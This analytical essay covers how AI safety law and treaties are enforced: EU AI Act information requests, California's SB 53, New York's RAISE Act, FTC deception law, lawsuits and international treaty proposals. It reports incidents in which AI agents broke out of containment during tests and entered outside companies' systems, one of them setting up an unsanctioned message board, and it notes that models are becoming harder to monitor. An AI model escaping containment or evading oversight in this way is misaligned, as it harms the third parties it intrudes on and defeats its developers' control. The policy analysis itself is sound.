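Accounts of the first enforcement actions give different dates, mainly because the Commission sent more than one round of questions. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the first formal requests went out on 24 August 2026. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, confirmed them on 29 August, and a spokesman told the news service MLex that they had gone to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that Virkkunen said the questions covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

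The letters were titled "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, a company may decline to answer a simple request but may not answer it falsely, and the Commission must issue a formal decision to compel a reply. The AI Act does not make that distinction. Under Article 91, the provider must supply what the Commission asks for and can be fined for failing to do so. The title probably means that the Commission regarded the letters as routine supervision rather than an accusation.

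The second round of requests concerned the summer's incidents, in which agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside organisations during tests. Press reports say the two companies had volunteered documents, which the AI Office found insufficient. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* confirms that the panel has contributed questions to these requests since a special meeting on 9 October. The companies had to list every case in which a model breached containment, say whether the EU was affected, and describe what they had changed as a result. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

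In its account of this round, the Commission names only OpenAI and Anthropic. Yet Google disclosed on 18 September that a Gemini model had entered three real companies' systems during a cybersecurity test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was still assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). It has not found that either company broke the law.

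Compulsion already seems to make some difference. Bertuzzi (2026) reported that in March 2026, before the Commission's powers applied, an official complained that larger providers were hesitant to share information, even in the training data summary that the Act required. The EU spent months asking for access to Anthropic's Mythos model before the company agreed in June. The Commission can now set a deadline and fine a provider that misses it.

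The AI Office's staff is small for the work. Pisonero Hernández reports, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, that Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament the office had more than 140 staff, with over 40 in its AI safety unit. In late July, Stan (2026) put the unit at 36 in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Either figure for the unit is about one person for each company that received a request. Christoph cites a recommendation from the think tank Pour Demain for at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Uuk describes an open letter in which civil society groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers ask the EU to build the capacity to check what companies declare about compute and test results. That capacity is the weakest part of the system, because a small office with wide legal powers will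 still depend mostly on what companies send it.

### Models that stay inside the company

OpenAI and Anthropic could argue that the Act does not cover the summer's incidents because the agents escaped during testing. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model is placed on the market or put into service. The European Commission's public guide, *Scope and objectives*, describes the same exemption. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the law was not written with agents escaping during tests in mind, and called it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escape as putting the agent into service.

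An anonymous Commission official said that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report. The comparison explains why a regulator should have this power, but it does not show that the Act grants it.

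The Commission has several legal arguments, some stronger than others. One is that the exemption in Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and Hugging Face's servers were real-world systems. But the Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, and OpenAI did not intend the agents to attack another company.

A better argument is that some of the Act's duties can apply during development. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the compute threshold, which can happen before training ends. Once a company has released a model, the Commission can also ask how it assessed the model's risks beforehand, and a serious escape during testing would be relevant to the answer. This argument fails for a model that the company never releases.

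Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, has argued that the Act can apply to models used only inside a company. In its reading, the rules apply once a company deploys a system internally, because the Act treats supplying a system for one's own use in the EU as putting it into service. They may also apply when staff in the EU use the output of a system that runs abroad. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, likewise warns companies not to assume that a model kept in-house is out of scope.

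Recital 97 of the Act, one of the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, supports part of this reading. It says the duties should not apply to a provider's own model if the provider uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others, and if the model does not affect people's rights. This implies that the duties could cover a model that writes most of the code for a company's public products. But recitals only guide interpretation, and this one doesn't settle whether a model running only in California is on the European market.

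The companies seem to have the stronger case on contained testing, while the Commission seems to have the stronger case on models that they later release. The law is least clear about a powerful model that a company uses for its own research and never sells. Anthropic's pause on releasing new advanced models makes this question pressing, because developers can keep using such models internally. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal analysis, calls this a structural gap and notes that American states have begun to regulate development more directly.

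### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold, and counts the compute used in later retraining. Its main duties fall on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A developer of that size must:

- publish a safety framework, follow it, review it every year, and explain any significant change within 30 days;
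- publish a report with each new frontier model, including a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risk;
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, normally every three months;
- report a critical safety incident to that office within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger;
- give employees an anonymous way to report dangers, and not retaliate against those who do.

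SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about whether the developer follows its own framework. The state attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. The law does not let officials test a model or take it off the market.

SB 53's main innovation is requiring companies to follow their own frameworks, so a company that ignores its framework breaks the law even if nobody is hurt. But the company writes the framework, and it could violate any specific promise it includes, so a careful lawyer would advise writing a vaguer one. A company that keeps a separate voluntary policy, as Anthropic does, can make more ambitious promises there without legal risk, but those promises are unenforceable under SB 53.

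The incident rule is narrow. Three of its four kinds of incident require a death, an injury or an actual catastrophe. The fourth occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The agents that attacked Hugging Face injured nobody, so the duty to report would depend on whether their unsanctioned message board and other behaviour met the fourth definition. A rule that covered any unauthorised entry into another organisation's computers would be much easier to apply.

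The whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. The protection covers reports of a serious danger or a breach of the law to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. It does not extend to reports to outside evaluators such as METR. The dispute over OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers partly concerns the researchers' communications with METR. An employee who wants the law's protection when reporting outside the company would therefore need to go to an official, who may understand the technical problem less well than an evaluator would.

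### New York's RAISE Act and the federal attempt to override the states

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law. It uses the same compute and revenue thresholds and also requires developers to publish safety frameworks. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

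The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 was much stronger. It would have forbidden the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The final law dropped that ban and kept the disclosure duties. It also has no whistleblower section, so employees have to rely on New York's general labour law.

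| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Evaluation of models, including source code | None | None |
| Compelled disclosure | Any information needed to check compliance | Framework, model reports, internal-use summaries, incidents | Framework, model information, incidents |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
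| Power to remove a model | Yes | No | No |
| Enforceable from | 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

The House of Representatives and President Trump have both tried to override state AI laws. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing many of them, but in July the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. That December Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states' broadband funding. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so a general override needs an act of Congress. Congress remains deadlocked on AI, and the Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 elections, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres, according to the Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. An override that doesn't replace the state duties with federal ones has therefore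 probably become less likely.

Supporters of a single federal law reasonably argue that separate state laws could raise compliance costs, since a developer could eventually face fifty definitions of an incident. California and New York have reduced this problem by using similar terms, and SB 53 lets a developer satisfy California's incident rule by following an equivalent federal rule that the state has approved.

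### When a broken promise counts as deception

Laws that do not mention AI can also penalize a company for breaking a safety promise. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act bans deceptive business practices, and the FTC treats a statement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers acting reasonably and matters to their decisions. A developer's statements could meet that test if it announced an independent audit and never held one, or claimed to follow its safety framework while secretly ignoring it.

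US privacy law grew partly through the enforcement of company promises. In 2012 Facebook settled charges that it had broken its promises to users about their data, and accepted an FTC order that barred it from misrepresenting its privacy practices. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated the order. The penalty depended on the order, because the FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deception.

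The FTC can also compel disclosure. Bot Mutiny cites reports that in October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena, for documents on safety incidents. The White House Accord has no penalty of its own, but the FTC could bring a case against a company that falsely told customers it had hired the auditor it promised.

State law can go further. California's Unfair Competition Law lets officials seek up to $2,500 per violation, even in a first case, and courts can count many violations in one campaign. In 2020 a judge ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay about $344 million for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, and an appeal court later reduced the amount to about $302 million. The law can also cover a company's statements about its conduct, not only its products. In 2002 the California Supreme Court let a case against Nike proceed over its public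 defence of working conditions in its suppliers' factories.

Deception law is a poor fit for some safety promises. A company that announces a weaker policy before acting on it, roughly as Anthropic did with its commitment to pause, has not misled future customers. Vague wording such as "as appropriate" lets a defendant argue that it kept its promise. A prosecutor might also struggle to show that people chose a chatbot because of its maker's framework on biological weapons. SB 53 removes this last problem by banning false statements about catastrophic risk whether or not any customer relied on them.

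### Two California lawsuits

Two lawsuits from November 2026 could extend these general laws to frontier AI. Neither has produced a ruling on whether the defendants broke the law.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November, the Los Angeles Times reported. The state alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. Because the allegation concerns how OpenAI built and tested its agents, the state may be able to win without proving that the company broke a specific promise. OpenAI's test records and internal warnings would be important evidence of what it could foresee. A lawsuit lets the state demand such records under a court's supervision, which SB 53 by itself does not. But a lawsuit takes years and examines a failure that has already happened.

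The other suit began on 12 November in San Francisco, where Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal, the nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and quote company leaders' warnings that the technology could threaten humanity.

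The nonprofits face a harder task than the state because private parties who sue under the Unfair Competition Law must show that they lost money or property. In 2023 the California Supreme Court accepted that an organisation can meet this test by spending its own resources to counter a harmful practice, which may help the nonprofits. Judges can also decline cases that would require them to set complex economic policy, and halting an entire industry's research would be an extreme example. If the suit succeeded, executives could become less candid because they would learn that public warnings about their products become evidence against them, which would make it harder for outsiders to judge the risk.

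### Comparing the fines

Suppose that a developer with €20 billion in annual turnover would gain €100 million by releasing a model in breach of its safety duties, and that one euro equals one dollar. The three laws compare as follows under the deterrence condition, *pS* > *G*.

| Law | Maximum penalty for one violation | Expected penalty at a 30% chance | Chance needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
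| EU AI Act | €600 million | €180 million | 17% |
| SB 53 | $1 million | $300,000 | No chance is high enough |
| RAISE Act, later violation | $3 million | $900,000 | No chance is high enough |

The maximum European penalty is about eleven days of the firm's turnover, and California's is about 26 minutes. At a 30% chance of punishment, California would have to prove 334 separate violations to make the release unprofitable. SB 53 does not specify how to count violations, so a court might treat a long breach as many, but no developer would plan on it finding hundreds.

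The European figure is less certain than it looks because 3% is a ceiling, and the Commission must consider the breach's seriousness and duration when setting a fine. Under another EU law, the Digital Services Act, it fined the social network X €120 million in December 2025, two years after opening the case. A fine of that size on the example firm would deter the release only if the chance of punishment exceeded 83%. Political pressure lowers that chance further. The Next Web reports that President Trump threatened "substantial" tariffs after the EU fined Google in July under its competition rules for digital platforms. If a lead over rivals were worth €1 billion, even the maximum fine would not deter the release.

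Withdrawal from the market could cost the firm more than the maximum fine. If it sold €5 billion a year of services in the EU that depended on the model, the sales lost in 44 days would equal that fine. But the Commission would also take the service away from European customers, who would complain, and the firm could keep using the model elsewhere.

California's small penalty can still deter breaches that are cheap to avoid and easy to see. A developer might save $200,000 in staff time by not publishing a framework, but anyone can see that the document is missing. With a 90% chance of a $1 million penalty, the expected penalty is $900,000, so publishing is the better choice. The penalty is less likely to deter a developer from secretly skipping a test that the framework requires, because outsiders are unlikely to notice and an earlier release may be worth millions.

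## Treaties and international agencies for AI

A treaty could reach AI developers wherever they work, whereas California's attorney general cannot inspect a data centre in Shanghai and the European Commission's powers depend on a model having some link to the European market. Governments have so far signed two AI treaties: a human rights convention that is not yet in force and an agreement founding a cooperation organisation in Shanghai. Neither appears to let outsiders inspect a model. Researchers have proposed much stronger agreements, including one that would cap training compute and permit sabotage against violators.

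### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 member states that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024. It describes the convention as the first legally binding international treaty on AI. Parties must keep their use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must assess risks repeatedly, let people challenge decisions based on AI, and make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system. These duties are better suited to organisations that use AI to make decisions about people, such as a welfare office rejecting claims, than to laboratories that train frontier models.

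The Council of Europe's AI convention binds nobody yet. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan, but only the EU has ratified, on 15 May 2026. Wahl's *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention* explains that the convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so the convention still needs four more ratifications, including those three, and then at least three months must pass. Until a signatory ratifies, it has only the general duty under the Vienna Convention not to defeat the treaty's purpose.

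Parties to the convention may choose how it applies to private companies. They can apply its principles to companies directly, as Norway has said it will, or take "other appropriate measures", as Ukraine has chosen to do. The EU has declared that it will meet the obligation through its AI Act, so the convention adds little for a developer that already has duties under the Act.

The convention does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also excludes research and development, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Most of what a frontier developer does before release would therefore fall outside the convention, as it may fall outside the AI Act.

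A Conference of the Parties, made up of government representatives, will monitor compliance. Each party reports to it within two years of joining and periodically after that. The conference can hold public hearings and make recommendations, but it has no inspectors and cannot fine anyone. A party may leave on about three months' notice. The convention requires each party to have an independent domestic oversight body with the powers it needs, and any real inspections would probably come from these bodies.

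### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. According to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), WAICO will be an independent intergovernmental organisation based in Shanghai. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the founders, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries. The United States did not sign.

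Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reports that China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November. Three days later, according to Xinhua, the Chinese foreign ministry said the organisation had 38 founding members and was still being set up. The Russian government accepted the agreement in a decision published on 18 November, according to the Russian news agency Sputnik.

The official accounts mention no power for the organisation to inspect, demand information or impose penalties. China's state broadcaster CCTV reported in July that the agreement covers the organisation's purposes, principles, functions, structure, decision procedures and membership. The organisation's priorities are training and technical help for developing countries, matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and supporting the UN's work on AI governance. CCTV added that joining would put no unnecessary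 constraints on a country's AI development, an assurance that would be hard to reconcile with an inspectorate.

WAICO could still provide the kind of incentive that made nuclear inspections acceptable. States that renounced nuclear weapons accepted inspectors in return for promised help with peaceful nuclear technology. WAICO offers help with AI but does not require inspections. Its members could later require countries to declare their large data centres before using shared computing power, which would give poorer countries a reason to disclose them. This would have little effect on China, because it is the country most likely to provide the computing power. It is also the member whose developers most need inspecting.

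### Four proposals for something stronger

Four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that regards superintelligent AI as an extinction risk, wrote the most detailed draft AI treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews earlier ideas and proposes a conditional treaty, under which countries would keep developing AI unless the risks became unacceptable. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), OpenAI's leaders suggested an agency like the IAEA. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an international body that would certify countries rather than companies.

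| Proposal | Trigger | Inspector | Penalty | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's coalition agreement | Training above 10²⁴ operations, or above 10²³ when adapting an existing model | A new technical body, plus members' intelligence agencies | Trade restrictions, then sabotage or force | Twelve months' notice, under supervision |
| Conditional treaty | A compute threshold for audits, and a finding of unacceptable risk for a pause | A network of national AI institutes | An order to pause development | No clause drafted |
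| Agency modelled on the IAEA | A threshold of capability or compute | The agency's own staff | Limits on deployment, with no means of enforcement specified | Unspecified, but three months' notice under the nuclear treaty |
| Jurisdictional certification | A country's failure to meet oversight standards | An International AI Organization | Loss of trade with certified countries | A country may leave, but then trades as uncertified |

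### A coalition with a compute cap

MIRI's agreement would begin with a coalition led by the United States and China. It would cap training runs at 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The earlier example run of 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations would be 350 times the cap. People could keep using existing AI applications that the parties considered safe. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would be legal if the developer declared them and let inspectors monitor them.

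Members would have to register any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s and keep it in a monitored facility. This limit is strict, but it would keep unregistered groups too small to train large models quickly. At the speeds assumed in the earlier example, 16 chips perform 6.4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, so they would take about six months to reach 10²³ operations and five years to reach 10²⁴. With 5,000 hidden chips, a cheat could reach 10²⁴ in under six days, compared with 58 days for the EU's threshold. Monthly inspections would be too infrequent to catch this in time, so the draft relies on knowing where the chips are at all times.

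The agreement would also ban some research, including work on more efficient training methods, because such methods would undermine the cap. This ban would be the hardest part to verify, since a new algorithm is much easier to hide than a building full of chips. Inspectors would have to rely mainly on interviews, whistleblowers and knowing what prominent researchers were working on. Many scientists would regard this monitoring as surveillance of legitimate work, and a government could abuse it to watch its critics.

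The draft's penalties are much harsher than those of any arms control treaty described so far. Given credible evidence that someone was building superintelligence, members could restrict trade, seize chips, sabotage the project with cyberattacks or, as a last resort, destroy the facility. Members could also take these measures against countries outside the coalition. The UN Charter forbids force against another state except in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval, and a treaty cannot waive that protection for a state that never signed it. The draft's justification is that a superintelligence would endanger every country, so members would be defending themselves, but few governments now accept that a training run can amount to an armed attack.

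Harsh penalties raise *S* in the inequality *pS* > *G*, but they could also lower *p*, because governments that feared strikes like those on Iran would declare fewer data centres. The draft's withdrawal provisions are more convincing. During the one-year notice period, inspectors would check that the withdrawing country could not build banned systems afterwards, for example by overseeing the removal of its chips. A government determined to keep its chips could still expel the inspectors, as North Korea did.

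The authors think the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, but they concede that the political will does not exist.

### A treaty that waits for a warning

The conditional treaty would be easier to sign because it requires less at the start. Companies developing models above a compute threshold would undergo audits of their models, security and governance. A network of national AI institutes would oversee the audits and could order a pause if it found the risk unacceptable. A government that thinks the danger is exaggerated could sign expecting that the pause would never happen, while a more worried government would value having the mechanism in place.

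Both governments would then have a reason to argue about the finding. Anthropic's old policy gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, and a national institute would have a similar incentive if the finding halted its own country's leading developer. The treaty could reduce this problem by having institutes from other countries judge each model. It could also copy the nuclear rule that lets the Board act on a failure to verify alone, so that a developer would have to pause if the institutes could not establish that its model was acceptably safe. Since behavioural tests cannot currently certify safety, that rule might pause every frontier model at once.

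The institutes are not ready for this role either. Their international network doesn't include China, and each member would first need a domestic law giving its institute the right to enter a developer's premises and stop a training run.

### An atomic energy agency for AI

OpenAI's leaders suggested in 2023 that the world would eventually need "something like an IAEA for superintelligence efforts". The agency would inspect systems above a threshold, test whether they met safety standards, require audits, and restrict how widely developers could deploy the systems. It would leave other questions, such as what a chatbot may say, to individual countries. Companies could first adopt voluntarily what the agency might one day require, and national governments could then make it law.

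This plan would let the agency restrict deployment, but the IAEA has no power to approve reactors or stop a country from switching one on. The agency would be closer to a national drug regulator, which keeps a medicine off the market until its maker shows it is safe. No international body has that power over a major industry in the United States or China, and the proposal doesn't explain why either country would grant it.

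Copying the IAEA's actual powers would be more realistic, but the agency would then need another way to enforce its findings, because both countries can veto penalties in the Security Council. It could report a breach to all its members at once and let each apply penalties agreed in advance, such as stopping chip exports. Those penalties would probably work on a country that imports its chips, but they would work less well on the United States, whose companies design most of the advanced ones.

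### Certifying countries instead of companies

Under jurisdictional certification, an International AI Organization would certify countries whose own regulators had adequate rules, staff and enforcement powers. It would not need to enter companies' laboratories. Certified countries would ban imports of goods made using AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell specialised chips to those countries. Trager and colleagues suggest making both restrictions a condition of certification, so that each new member would make it more expensive for the remaining countries to stay out.

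A company's secrets would stay with its own government, which should make the scheme easier to accept than foreign inspections. The scheme covers only civilian AI, so no country would have to open its military data centres. A small country without frontier developers could join cheaply. A country that tried to attract developers with lax rules would lose access to markets.

Aviation already has an international system for checking whether governments enforce safety standards. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states, sets the standards but does not certify airlines or aircraft. Since 1999 it has audited how well each government supervises its aviation industry. Auditors use a standard list of questions about matters such as pilot licensing, airworthiness and accident investigation, and ICAO publishes a score for each country. If a government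 is letting airlines fly without meeting minimum standards, ICAO can declare a "significant safety concern". ICAO cannot ground the airlines, but other governments can bar them from their airspace.

In 2015 ICAO raised a concern about Thailand, whose regulator had not properly checked its airlines. Japan and South Korea blocked new flights by Thai carriers. Thailand replaced the regulator with a new authority and checked its airlines again, and ICAO withdrew the concern in October 2017.

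The United States runs its own version through the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which assesses the regulators of countries whose airlines fly to America or want to. If a regulator fails, the country falls to Category 2. Its airlines may keep their existing American routes but cannot add any, and American airlines cannot sell seats on those flights under their own flight numbers. Mexico was in Category 2 from May 2021 to September 2023. During that time, American airlines could expand on routes between the two countries, but Mexican airlines could not. India was in Category 2 for 14 months from January 2014 and hired more safety inspectors to have the downgrade lifted.

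The FAA began assessing other countries' aviation safety oversight in 1992, two years after a Colombian airliner ran out of fuel near New York and 73 people died. ICAO audits became compulsory in 1999. The EU or the United States could likewise act alone on AI before an international system exists, by setting conditions for countries as well as for individual models.

The obvious weakness is the system's reliance on the most powerful country. The FAA has great influence over other regulators, yet it had delegated much of the safety work on the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people. After the second crash, on 10 March 2019, China grounded the model on 11 March, European regulators on 12 March, and the FAA only on 13 March. A certified regulator can fail badly, but other countries could protect themselves, even when the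 most powerful regulator failed, because they controlled their own airspace.

Countries have less control over goods made with AI than over foreign aircraft. Airport officials can identify an aircraft by the registration painted on its side, but customs officers cannot tell whether an uncertified model designed a car part or wrote a line of code. An import ban on goods made with AI would therefore be extremely hard to apply, and exporters could challenge it under World Trade Organization rules, which allow exceptions for national security and for protecting life. Restrictions on chip exports and on direct sales of AI services would be much easier to enforce.

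The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is an encouraging precedent for using trade restrictions to bring countries into a treaty. It limited trade in those chemicals with countries that stayed out, and every UN member eventually joined. But joining also became easier as substitutes became available and richer members paid poorer ones to switch. A country that believes frontier AI will decide its military future has no such substitute.

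### AI agents that refuse to break a treaty

Treaties could also be enforced through AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own. *Treaty-Following AI*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, develops a proposal for governments and companies to build their agents to refuse any action that breaches a particular treaty. It extends an earlier proposal for agents that refuse to break national law.

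Suppose two countries agree to MIRI's cap and an official asks an AI agent to schedule a training run of 5 × 10²⁴ operations. The agent checks the request against the agreement, finds that the run is five times the limit, and declines. Compliance would not depend on a court or on another government's willingness to retaliate, because the breach would not happen. If governments come to rely on agents for much of their work, such refusals could constrain them more than a treaty that officials can quietly ignore.

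The idea has serious problems. The official could evade the limit by splitting the job among ten agents, because each would receive a legal run of 5 × 10²³ operations. Agents also depend on their operators for information, so false figures would go undetected without any tampering.

Each side would also need to know that the other was using treaty-following agents. Inspectors might eventually be able to use secure chips to confirm that a machine was running the model they had tested. But this would not show that the tests were good enough, and the operator could still give the forbidden task to a different model or to a person. The agent break-ins of 2026 also suggest that developers cannot yet make agents reliably obey even much simpler rules.

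Governments often disagree in good faith about what a treaty requires, and each would want its AI agents to apply its own reading. The two sides could agree on one model to interpret the text, or have their agents refer doubtful cases to a joint human commission, which would be slower but much easier for both to accept.

A breach by one party can entitle the other to suspend a treaty. An AI agent that kept complying after the other side had cheated would leave its own country exposed, which no defence ministry would want. But if the country could tell its agents that the treaty no longer applied, it could do so dishonestly. Any such override would have to create a record that the other side could see, and governments would still have to judge each other's reasons for using it.

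Treaty-following agents would be most useful for preventing unintended breaches. Chayes and Chayes argue that many breaches are not calculated, and an agent could keep an official from breaching a treaty through a misread limit or a forgotten notification deadline. Such agents would do very little to stop a government that had decided to cheat.

### What Washington and Beijing want

Any of these agreements would need both the United States and China, whose governments want different things. President Trump's administration prefers voluntary promises from companies, as in the White House Accord, and rejects global regulation. The United States signed the Council of Europe convention in 2024, under President Biden, but has not ratified it. A treaty with an inspectorate would need 67 Senate votes if the president submitted it for approval in the usual way. Bilateral talks with Beijing have produced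 only a dialogue and an incident channel with no published threshold.

China is building international institutions for AI. Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes a 17 June press conference on a government white paper on global governance, a month before the signing in Shanghai. The foreign ministry emphasises practical cooperation with developing countries. This is a sensible way to win influence, because many of those countries want access to AI more than limits on it. It also lets China present itself as the champion of global AI governance without accepting inspectors at home.

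The United States and China are backing separate arrangements. China has not signed the European convention, and the United States has not joined WAICO. Neither arrangement would prevent a narrower deal between the two countries or make one more likely.

Disagreement among governments also limited a UN decision on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human input. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start drafting international rules. Experts have two years to produce a text, but governments left open whether the rules would be legally binding, as The Science Diplomat reported in "U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty". The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. The conference works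 by consensus, so either could have blocked a stronger decision.

After 13 years, the decision to grant a drafting mandate is real progress, and some campaigners will see it as a breakthrough. But the rules could still be a non-binding political declaration.

### Negotiating against the clock

| Agreement | Work began | Signed | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1980 | January 1993 | April 1997 |
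| Mine Ban Treaty | October 1996 | December 1997 | March 1999 |
| New START | 2009 | April 2010 | February 2011 |
| Council of Europe AI convention | 2019 | September 2024 | Not yet |
| WAICO agreement | July 2025 | July 2026 | Organisation still being set up in November 2026 |
| Autonomous weapons rules | 2013 | Draft due in 2028 | Legal status undecided |

The quick agreements had advantages that a strong AI treaty would lack. New START had only two parties, and they could draw on decades of earlier arms treaties. Supporters of the Mine Ban Treaty finished it in 14 months by leaving the UN talks, which required consensus, and going ahead without the United States, Russia or China. WAICO took less than a year, but its members seem to have accepted few obligations. The Chemical Weapons Convention, the closest precedent for inspecting AI developers, took 17 years from the first working group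 to entry into force.

A compute limit can become obsolete long before that. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better algorithms halve the compute needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. If that rate held for the two years that the autonomous weapons experts have, a model that needs 10²⁵ operations today would need only 1.25 × 10²⁴. Over five years the requirement would fall by a factor of about 180, so a developer who obeyed MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ operations in 2031 could match a run of 1.8 × 10²⁶ operations today, about half the size of the earlier example run. The rate is uncertain and may not last, but negotiators would be unwise to settle on a number early and then spend years negotiating the other terms.

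Negotiations can also speed up suddenly. Talks on a nuclear test ban had dragged on for years, but in July 1963, nine months after the Cuban missile crisis, American, British and Soviet negotiators met in Moscow and finished the treaty text in under two weeks. They managed it partly by leaving out underground tests, because the United States wanted at least seven inspections a year and the Soviet Union had offered two or three. Other countries could detect atmospheric tests from a distance, so the treaty did not need inspectors.

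A serious AI accident might produce the same urgency, but governments could not leave out inspections in the same way. If they started work on chip meters only after the accident, they could sign a treaty within weeks but be unable to check compliance for years.
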